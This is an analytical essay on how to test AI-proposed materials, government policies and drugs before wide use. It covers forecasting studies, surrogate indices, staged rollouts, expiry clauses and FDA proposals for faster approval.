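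A failed material can be harder to withdraw than a failed drug, which doctors can stop prescribing. From the 1950s to the 1990s, British builders used a lightweight concrete called RAAC in the roofs of schools and hospitals. In August 2023, days before the start of term, the government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings that contained it, because the roofs might collapse without warning. The schools needed props, temporary classrooms or new roofs.

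Under the rule for early release, how likely a material must be to work depends on how long it would stay in use. Suppose further tests would delay a good material by three years, and a bad one does a quarter as much harm each year as a good one does good. A material that would stay in buildings for 30 years should then have at least a 71% chance of working before anyone installs it widely. For a part that mechanics replace after three years, a 20% chance is enough. The same evidence could therefore justify using a new alloy in a replaceable pump part but not in the frame of a hospital.

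Nuclear plant operators can also keep checking a material they can't easily remove. They place samples of the reactor vessel's steel inside the vessel, closer to the core than the wall is, and take some out every few years to test how easily they break. The samples absorb radiation faster than the wall does, so they can reveal weakening years before the vessel reaches the same state.

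## Testing policies proposed by AI

Policies are harder to test than drugs or materials. A national law applies to everyone at once, which leaves nobody to compare.

The results can also take decades to appear. In the 1990s, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment offered vouchers to randomly chosen families in public housing so they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. For more than ten years, researchers found no gain in earnings. But when the youngest children reached their mid-twenties, those who had moved before the age of 13 earned about 31% more than the comparison group. A government that wanted results within five years would have dropped the programme.

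Some policies can start in some towns and not others, but this takes many towns. If N people live in towns of m people each, and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between towns, the trial is worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people randomised one by one. Suppose 20 towns of 10,000 people take part and ρ is 0.01. The trial covers 200,000 people but is about as informative as an ordinary trial of 2,000.

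People also change their behaviour in response to a rule. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, the number of patients leaving the department spiked just before the limit. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Tennessee found that young children learned more in small classes. When California cut class sizes statewide from 1996, schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers. They hired many without full credentials, and experienced teachers left poor districts for new jobs in richer ones. Evaluators could not establish whether the smaller classes had raised achievement.

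Finally, people disagree about what counts as success. A higher minimum wage may raise pay for most low-paid workers and put others out of work. A trial could measure both effects, but it can't settle how many lost jobs a given pay rise is worth.

### What governments use AI for

An AI system can write the text of a rule, propose what the rule should do, or predict the rule's effects. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, similarly separates drafting from choosing subjects for rules and setting their content. Most documented government uses involve drafting rules or choosing which ones to delete.

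In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and a rule could be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a formal proposal, but one employee recalled that the regulation itself was missing. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Writing a rule can take months or years, so AI could save a lot of time, but finding out whether the rule makes travel safer takes as long as before.

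Other projects aim to remove rules. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* describes a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, to put half of all federal regulations (about 100,000 rules) on a "delete list". According to documents obtained by FedScoop, an AI tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each of the housing department's rules. Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and staff would decide.

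Deleting a rule changes policy, so this comes closer to proposing policy than drafting does. But the tool searches for rules that the law no longer requires, and doesn't assess whether tenants or borrowers would be worse off without them. It is also unclear how widely the tool has been used. Three employees told the Washington Post that the housing department had used it. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking, notes that the department has not commented on whether it deployed SweetREX, a deregulation tool that a DOGE associate built and pitched to the department.

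Virginia launched a pilot in July 2025 that uses AI agents to find regulations to cut, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Achievements* lists more than 119,000 requirements removed or streamlined, 11.9 million words of guidance cut, and $1.4 billion saved each year. These totals include work done without AI. The number of requirements removed is a poor surrogate endpoint because it counts removing a pointless form the same as removing a useful safety check.

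The United Arab Emirates has a broader plan, in which AI would write and revise laws using a database that tracks how they affect society, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the government's white paper prioritizes clear and coherent legislation over "faster law" and provides for human oversight. Tracking could reveal problems early, but without a comparison group it would not show whether a law caused them.

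Researchers can't easily compare how AI-written rules and other rules turn out, because US agencies don't disclose which rules AI helped to write. Dooling, a professor of administrative law, discusses this lack of disclosure in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling is concerned that people can't challenge improper use of AI in court if they don't know about it.

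*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies shouldn't use a language model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check it against every relevant precedent. A model's prediction that a policy will work is even harder to check, because testing it may take a trial lasting years.

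### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models can predict the results of many social experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested this on 276 field experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. Predictions were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because all the experiments were published, the model's training data may have included some of their results.

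Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used newer results to reduce this problem. Economists often register a plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave models these plans, without internet access, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The scores cover only papers whose results came out after the model's reported knowledge cutoff. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 of them:

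| Forecast for the same 862 questions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was about half that of someone who always predicted no effect. Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments, which estimate effects imprecisely. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If people's yearly earnings had a standard deviation of $20,000, an error of that size would be about $1,060 a year, which could be much of the earnings gain from a modest job programme.

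The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a government could use the width of the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

The sample is skewed towards policies that are easy to forecast. It includes only experiments with detailed plans and results that could be matched to the questions, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Nearly all the studies were randomised, and some had little to do with government policy, such as one on whether visitors to an online shop would buy something.

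A more serious limitation for AI-proposed policies is that nobody chose these experiments for their high forecasts. If a government picked the policy with the best forecast from 10,000 proposed by an AI system, it would tend to pick one whose forecast was too high, as happens with molecules chosen for their docking scores. This could happen even if the forecasts for ordinary experiments were accurate.

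### Whether simulated people can replace a pilot

Researchers can have a model play thousands of individuals, some of whom are subject to the policy, instead of asking it for a forecast. This looks more like a trial, and researchers can compare the simulated answers with real people's. But realistic answers don't guarantee a good estimate of the policy's effect.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models can estimate the effects of interventions. They used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries from an experiment that tried 11 ways of changing beliefs and behaviour on climate change. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions'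 effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models.

When the researchers made the simulated people more realistic by showing the language models example answers from similar people, the individual predictions improved, but the errors in estimated effects grew in 8 of 9 cases. In the worst case, the error for behaviour rose from 8 points to 44. The models seem to have overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in one model's basic simulation. A government that relied on this simulation might choose a campaign that changes opinions and expect it to change behaviour too.

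Li and Ji used small, older models, and Vivalt's results suggest that more capable ones forecast better. Training on past experiments may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on data from 210 experiments. Its predictions for new studies matched the spread of human answers 36% better. But this measures realism, which Li and Ji found to be a weak guide to how accurately a model predicts effects.

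The effects of many policies depend on how people influence one another. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o simulate small groups making foreign-policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, the effect went in the same direction as in human groups. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run with people.

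Simulations are worse at predicting who benefits from a policy than at predicting its average effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on another factor, such as a person's age. A policy that helps on average may still harm a particular group, and a simulation could easily miss that.

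*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated participants unreliable and explores other uses for model predictions. One approach is to question a small number of real people, measure the errors in the model's predictions for them, and use those errors to correct the remaining predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from an unrepresentative human sample.

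A pilot also tests whether the policy can be carried out. Staff may misunderstand the rules, the payment system may fail, or eligible people may never apply. Simulating people's responses to a description of the policy does not reveal these problems.

### The surrogate index

When a real trial is possible but the outcome is years away, economists can predict that outcome from early results. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a method that combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction, called a *surrogate index*.

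The method uses two sets of data. The trial records who received the policy, their characteristics X and their short-term outcomes S, such as employment and pay after a year. Older records of other people contain X, S and the long-term outcome Y, such as earnings ten years later. Researchers use the older records to estimate

μ(S, X) = the average of Y among people with the same S and X

They calculate μ for everyone in the trial. The estimated long-term effect is the average μ of the treated group minus that of the comparison group.

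Suppose older records show that, among otherwise similar people, those who worked more in the first year earned more ten years later: $1,200 more a year for each extra ten percentage points of the first year spent in work, and another $300 for each extra $1,000 of first-year pay. If a training programme raises time in work by ten percentage points and first-year pay by $1,000, the predicted long-term gain is $1,500 a year.

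*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. One is that the trial gives a fair comparison, which randomisation ensures. The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is Prentice's condition again. Once researchers know S and X, learning whether a person received the policy must not improve the prediction of Y. If the training also gives people a certificate whose benefit appears only after five years, the index will not capture that benefit. The method combines short-term outcomes because including more of them makes surrogacy more plausible.

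The remaining assumption, *comparability*, is that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the older records and in the trial. A recession or a change in the job market could alter that relationship.

Hidden differences between people can also mislead. Motivated people tend to find work sooner and to earn more later, so the older records make early work look more valuable than it is. A programme that pushes everyone into jobs quickly will then seem too effective. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding leads to overestimates and can even hide long-term harm.

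*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a simple version of the surrogate index against longer-term results from 200 experiments at Netflix, using 14 days of data to predict effects on day 63. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But if only 5% of the changes had a detectable effect, an index that never found one would also agree 95% of the time. The researchers report recall of 79% and 65% for changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, so the index would have missed at least a fifth of them.

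Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. With employment data from the first year and a half, they could have estimated its effect on employment over nine years. The result is encouraging, but early employment is an unusually direct guide to later employment. A school reform meant to reduce crime 20 years later has no such obvious early measure.

### Pilots, staged rollouts and expiry clauses

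Governments also have ways to act before the evidence is complete. A *pilot* tries a policy on a small scale. A *staged rollout* introduces it in some places earlier than in others. An *expiry clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Mexico combined a staged rollout with randomisation in a programme, launched in 1997, that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics. The government could not reach every village at once, so among 506 villages it chose 320 at random to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited about a year and a half longer. More children continued into secondary school in the villages that started first. The trial did not permanently deny anyone the programme, but the clean comparison ended when the remaining villages joined, so a staged rollout mostly measures short-term effects.

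Pilots are useful only if governments wait for the results. Britain's New Deal for Young People, a programme for the unemployed, started in a few areas in January 1998 and expanded nationwide that April. A 2003 review for the Cabinet Office urged ministers to let pilots finish before deciding on a policy. Drug makers often finish their follow-up trials late, and ministers also have a reason to avoid results, since a failed pilot is embarrassing.

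Expiry clauses have a mixed record. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire after four years, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004. An evaluation for the Justice Department that year found it too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime, partly because people could keep the large magazines they already owned. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 US states passed laws that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them, and about a dozen later repealed or suspended those laws. These are prominent cases, so they can't show how often temporary measures are properly evaluated.

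Under the rule for early release, the case for adopting a policy early depends on whether legislators let bad policies expire. Suppose full testing would delay a good policy by three years, and a bad policy does a quarter as much harm each year as a good one does good. If bad policies last 20 years, early adoption is justified only when a policy has at least a 63% chance of working. If they always expire after five years, a 29% chance is enough. But if legislators renew half of the bad policies and these last the full 20 years, the threshold rises to 51%.

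Temporary policies can also have different effects from permanent ones. A company may not buy new equipment to meet a rule that might lapse, so a trial period could understate what the rule would achieve. A trial of a tax break may overstate its effect, because people hurry to use it before it ends.

None of the forecasting studies or trials described here measured how often AI-proposed policies work. The experiments tested ideas from researchers and governments, and Virginia's published totals don't separate AI's contribution. To find out, governments would have to record which proposals came from AI and test a random sample of them alongside proposals from people. Even then, if 30% of the human proposals worked, a trial of 50 proposals of each kind could reliably detect an advantage for AI only if at least 57% of the AI proposals worked.

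## Proposals for faster approval of AI-generated discoveries

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has worked in the White House, expects AI to speed up drug development. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* quotes his forecast of headlines such as "10 New Computationally Validated Drugs Discovered by One Company This Week", probably in the last quarter of the decade. He thinks Americans will not benefit, because the FDA's backlog will be at a record high. He predicts that a Silicon Valley drug company will threaten to move to a friendlier country, such as the United Arab Emirates, and that regulators will eventually clear the backlog in a way that many people, especially in the party out of power, consider reckless.

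A "computationally validated" drug is one that a model predicts will work. Companies apply to sell a drug only after human trials, so most of the queue Ball describes would form before the applications reached the FDA. The agency has 30 days to object to a first human trial and aims to finish a priority review in six months. Faster reviews would therefore remove only a small part of the delay.

### Trials, averages and old drugs

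Alex Tabarrok, the economist who posted Ball's forecast in September 2025, agrees with it and thinks medicine should become more like the work of a mechanic, who diagnoses a fault and repairs it without running a randomised trial. Trials measure average effects, which matter less as doctors divide diseases into more types. Researchers have split breast cancer, for example, into four types and then ten. Tabarrok argues that the FDA therefore rejects many drugs that could help some patients.

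A mechanic can check a repair by starting the engine. Doctors can check a treatment in a similar way when a drug has a large, quick effect, as imatinib did on blood counts. The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST also corrected the fault that doctors had diagnosed in each patient, but they raised the death rate. Nobody could have seen this harm in a single patient, because some heart attack survivors die without the drugs too.

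Better targeting can also make trials easier. Suppose a drug works in only a fifth of patients. In a trial of all patients, the average effect is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many people. If a test can identify the patients who will respond, a trial of 500 of them can replace one of 12,500. Recruitment gets harder only if the eligible group shrinks and the effect stays modest.

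In the nearer term, Tabarrok favours using AI to find new uses for approved drugs, which doctors can prescribe for any condition. His example is dexamethasone, an old steroid that doctors began giving to Covid patients within hours of hearing the results of RECOVERY, a British trial. He estimates that a million people would probably have died if the drug had first needed new FDA trials. OpenAI has made a similar case for AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences*.

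RECOVERY was itself a large randomised trial and produced its dexamethasone result in about three months. The drug reduced deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators but not among those who needed neither. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing for Covid, didn't reduce deaths. An approved drug comes with a safety record, and doctors can use it without new permission, but somebody still has to test whether it works for the new disease. Companies have little reason to pay for that test once the patent has expired.

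### Matching the test to the uncertainty

Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi propose in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, August 2026) that the FDA state which uncertainty each of its requirements should resolve. Under their proposal, the agency would accept a validated model, laboratory data or a small study if that could resolve the uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else could.

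They contrast a biosimilar, which is a near-copy of an existing biological drug, with an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has validated in humans. For the biosimilar, a patient trial may add little to laboratory comparisons with the original. The Alzheimer's drug needs a full trial, even if the algorithm predicts success with high confidence. They also want developers to test their models against patients' outcomes, not just against other models, and to show reviewers the training data, assumptions and known failures.

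A biosimilar can skip a trial because the original drug has already been through one. Most AI-designed drugs have no original. Zasocitinib comes fairly close to having one, since an approved drug blocks the same protein, but its dose, side effects and size of benefit were unknown before its trials. Rentosertib is a new molecule with a new target, so by this reasoning it would need the fullest testing.

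Companies and regulators may disagree about which uncertainty matters, but writing it down would still help. The main uncertainty about lurbinectedin was whether the drug alone was better than older chemotherapy. If the FDA had stated this, it would almost certainly have noticed that the confirmatory trial was testing a combination instead.

### Whether better drugs would shorten trials

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take about one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes time no matter how good the drug is.

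Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and the rats' response to a drug predicts the human response unusually well. About 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 58% by the same count (the FDA's figure for drugs in general is 25% to 30%). Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a phase 3 trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

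Amodei is partly right if AI finds drugs that are much more effective, not just more likely to work. To detect that a drug halves the death rate, a trial needs only about a tenth as many deaths as it would to detect a cut of one fifth, so it could be far smaller or shorter. But a short trial still couldn't reveal a side effect that takes three years to appear.

Teslo also doubts that AI can predict trial results with near certainty until it has learned from much more human data. Those data come from small early trials, so slow trials also slow the models' improvement.

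### Checking the reports of an "AI pathway"

On May 1, 2026, IntuitionLabs' *FDA Accelerated AI Pathway Pilot* (2026) reported that the FDA had chosen ten companies with AI-designed drugs for expedited review. The FDA's notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), had appeared two days earlier and doesn't support this. In it, the FDA requests comments on a proposed pilot, including how to select participants, and names no companies. The pilot concerns the use of AI in running early trials, for tasks such as recruiting patients and choosing doses. The pilot could include drugs designed without AI, and the notice doesn't offer AI-designed drugs an easier route to approval.

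The dates don't fit either. RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* says the FDA planned to publish selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. On May 28, the FDA (2026) extended the comment period. In July, RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported that companies and academics were asking what the pilot was supposed to achieve.

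### What the FDA has changed

FDA's main document on AI evidence is a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers models that produce evidence about safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs. Under the draft, a company defines the question, the model's role and the risk, then plans and carries out checks in proportion to the risk. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be.

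In one of the draft's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model's output alone would determine which trial participants could go home instead of spending 24 hours under observation, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the second check lowers the risk to medium. The guidance was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026).

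In April 2026, the FDA announced that two trials, one of an AstraZeneca lymphoma drug and one of an Amgen lung cancer drug, would report results to it as they came in (Axios, *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*). Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that 45% of the time between phase 1 and an application was "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration. The agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, saw an opportunity to save 20% to 40% of trial time. Both men had left by late July, though the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

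The FDA (2026) announced further steps in June as part of Operation TrialBlazer, a health department programme to speed up clinical research. These included a contact centre, a single web page on the rules for phase 1, and clearer limits on the manufacturing data companies need at that stage. The agency estimates that submitting only the necessary data could save companies 6 to 12 months. It also proposed a pilot that pairs drug makers with research institutions to prepare applications for first human trials. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that the pilot began in September. These steps bring drugs into phase 1 sooner, but more drugs will then wait for later trials unless those speed up too.

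The rare-disease plans come closest to changing the standard of proof. In September 2025, the FDA said that for some rare-disease drugs it would generally accept one adequate study, which could be single-arm, plus strong supporting evidence (FDA Law Blog, *Commissioner Makary and Center Directors Tidmarsh and Prasad Announce 2 New Programs*, 2025). The legal standard stayed the same, but a single-arm study often leaves more doubt about benefit than a randomised one.

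In October 2026, the FDA (2026) began work on a broader framework that would fit requirements to the evidence companies can realistically gather from few patients. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), Diamantas explains that the work is urgent because nearly 95% of people with rare diseases have no approved treatment, and he promises to maintain the highest standards. Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' group, accepts flexibility in how companies gather evidence, but not in "whether a drug must be shown to work." Citeline's *Threading The Needle* describes a lawyer's proposal to go further and create a new evidence standard for ultra-rare diseases. Current and former FDA officials consider this risky, partly because insurers might not pay for drugs approved under it.

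| FDA action | Speeds administration | Changes how evidence is gathered | Lowers the proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on AI models, January 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Rare-disease principles, September 2025 | Slightly | Yes | In practice, for some drugs |
| Real-time trials and proposed AI pilot, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operation TrialBlazer steps, June and September 2026 | Yes | Slightly | No |
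| Rare-disease framework, October 2026 | Possibly | Yes | Not yet decided |

None of these actions lets a company sell a drug because AI designed it or predicted that it would work.

### Selling a drug on a model's prediction

The most radical proposal would let companies sell a drug before any human trial. Even by Boston Consulting Group's optimistic estimate, AI-designed drugs have only a 9% to 18% chance of reaching the market. With a 10% chance of success, early release would be worthwhile only if a failed drug did less than a ninth as much harm each year as a working one did good. This calculation assumes that failed drugs would leave the market as soon as their trials ended.

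A patient with a fatal disease and no treatment might accept those odds, and could die waiting for trials. But US law already lets such patients seek drugs that are still in trials, without opening sales to everyone. General sales would make it harder to recruit people for trials, and a company could earn money from a drug it had never tested in people.

Supporters can also reply that predictions will improve. ARPA-H's *CATALYST program to fast-track safer medicines from lab to patients* describes a US government effort worth up to $125 million to improve them. Its manager says most drug candidates fail because researchers can't accurately predict drugs' effects in humans. If a new model predicted those effects accurately, its developer could show this by publishing the predictions before trials and comparing them with the results. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a model that served as the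 only evidence for a drug's benefit would need the strictest checks.

### Selling on a surrogate endpoint with the trial already enrolling

This proposal follows the accelerated approval model and adds the main lesson of its first 30 years, that the confirmatory trial should already be running at approval. According to FDA officials' figures, failed cancer drugs left the market 3.5 years sooner when it was.

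Waiting for enrolment to begin can still hurt patients. Suppose it delays every drug by six months, and a failed drug does a quarter as much harm each year as a working one does good. If half the drugs work, the delay is worthwhile only if it takes at least two years off the time that failed drugs spend on sale. That threshold falls to about ten months if 30% work and rises to six years if 75% do. If the early start accounts for at least two years of the 3.5-year gap, the delay would be justified in the first two cases but not the third.

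A company can avoid most of the delay by starting the trial before it applies for approval. Small companies may not be able to afford this, so the FDA needs to be able to make exceptions, as it did for elamipretide.

Starting a confirmatory trial early doesn't help if it tests something other than the approved use, as lurbinectedin's first one did. The design therefore needs a trial of that use, with an endpoint that matters to patients wherever practical.

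### Permission that expires unless confirmed

If approvals expired unless makers confirmed a benefit, Covis could not have kept Makena on sale by contesting its withdrawal.

Letting approvals expire hurts patients whose drugs work but whose trials are slow. Suppose approvals expire after five years, and the overdue trials would finish two years later. Taking all the overdue drugs off the market for those two years does more good than harm only if fewer than 20% of them work, again assuming that a failed drug does a quarter as much harm as a working one does good. If a year's supply also costs a quarter of what a working drug's yearly benefit is worth, the threshold rises to 40%. Drugs with overdue trials are less likely to work, but their chances are probably not very low.

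The better argument for expiry is that companies would finish their trials sooner. Expiry would matter most for long-delayed trials like pralatrexate's. Regulators could soften the rule by letting current patients continue treatment while stopping new prescriptions, or by granting one extension to a company that has finished enrolling patients. But they would have to refuse some extensions even when patients protested, and the partial return of Elevidys suggests that this would be difficult.

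### More testing with the same standard

The remaining design keeps the same standard of proof but makes trials faster or more numerous. For example, several drugs can share a comparison group, as in the RECOVERY trial. With 300 patients in each group, testing five drugs separately takes 3,000 patients, while testing them together takes 1,800 and gives each volunteer a five-in-six chance of getting a new drug.

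Australia has made early trials simpler to start. For most of them, the company can begin once an ethics committee has approved the trial and the company has notified the regulator. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites begin dosing about twice as fast as American ones. She suggests that the United States do the same for most early trials of small-molecule drugs, while the FDA keeps closer control of riskier products such as gene therapies.

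Better surrogate endpoints would also increase capacity, but any company can use one once researchers have validated it, so no company has much reason to pay for the validation. Getting bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo attributes this largely to data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process.

This design does little for people who are already ill. USC Schaeffer Center's *Recommendation 2 Advance Innovation for Rare Disease* (2025) notes that waiting years for a trial to finish can be fatal for patients outside it. Suppose faster trials cut the 3.1-year wait for a cancer drug by 30%, the middle of Walsh's range. Working drugs would then arrive 11 months sooner, and no failed drugs would go on sale. With the cancer timings and harms used earlier, selling the drug early does more good than this only if its chance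 of working is above about 30%. A regulator can also combine early sale with a faster confirmatory trial, which removes failed drugs sooner.

### What materials and policies would need

| Design | For a material | For a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a prediction | Only for small, replaceable uses where failure is safe | Only to choose which policies to pilot |
| Release on an early measure, with a longer test running | An owner who keeps testing samples and knows where the material is | A randomised rollout and money for long-term follow-up |
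| Permission that expires | A stop on new installations, plus a plan for existing ones | Results due before legislators vote on renewal |
| More testing | Shared test equipment and published failures | Towns and agencies that agree in advance to take part in trials |

A longer test can give useful warning about a material if the test samples age ahead of the material in buildings. Suppose the samples start a year before the first installation, and harsher conditions age them 1.5 times as fast as normal use. If the material lasts 12 years in a building, the samples fail when the oldest installation is seven years old, which leaves five years to repair or replace it. This works only if the harsher conditions speed up the same kind of damage that occurs in buildings, and if somebody has kept a list of the buildings that use the material.

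Approvals that expire suit policies better than materials, which are hard to remove once installed. A policy still needs an evaluator who starts work when the law takes effect. Otherwise it will reach its expiry date without evidence of whether it worked, as the 1994 US assault weapons ban did.

More testing is the easiest proposal to carry over from drugs, because it doesn't require anyone to accept an unproven product. For policies, the main limit on testing is the number of places that take part. In the earlier example of a trial in 20 towns of 10,000 people, doubling the number of towns would roughly double the information, while doubling the population of each town would add less than 1%. A government that wanted to test many AI-proposed policies would therefore need many towns willing to let chance decide which of them adopted a policy first.
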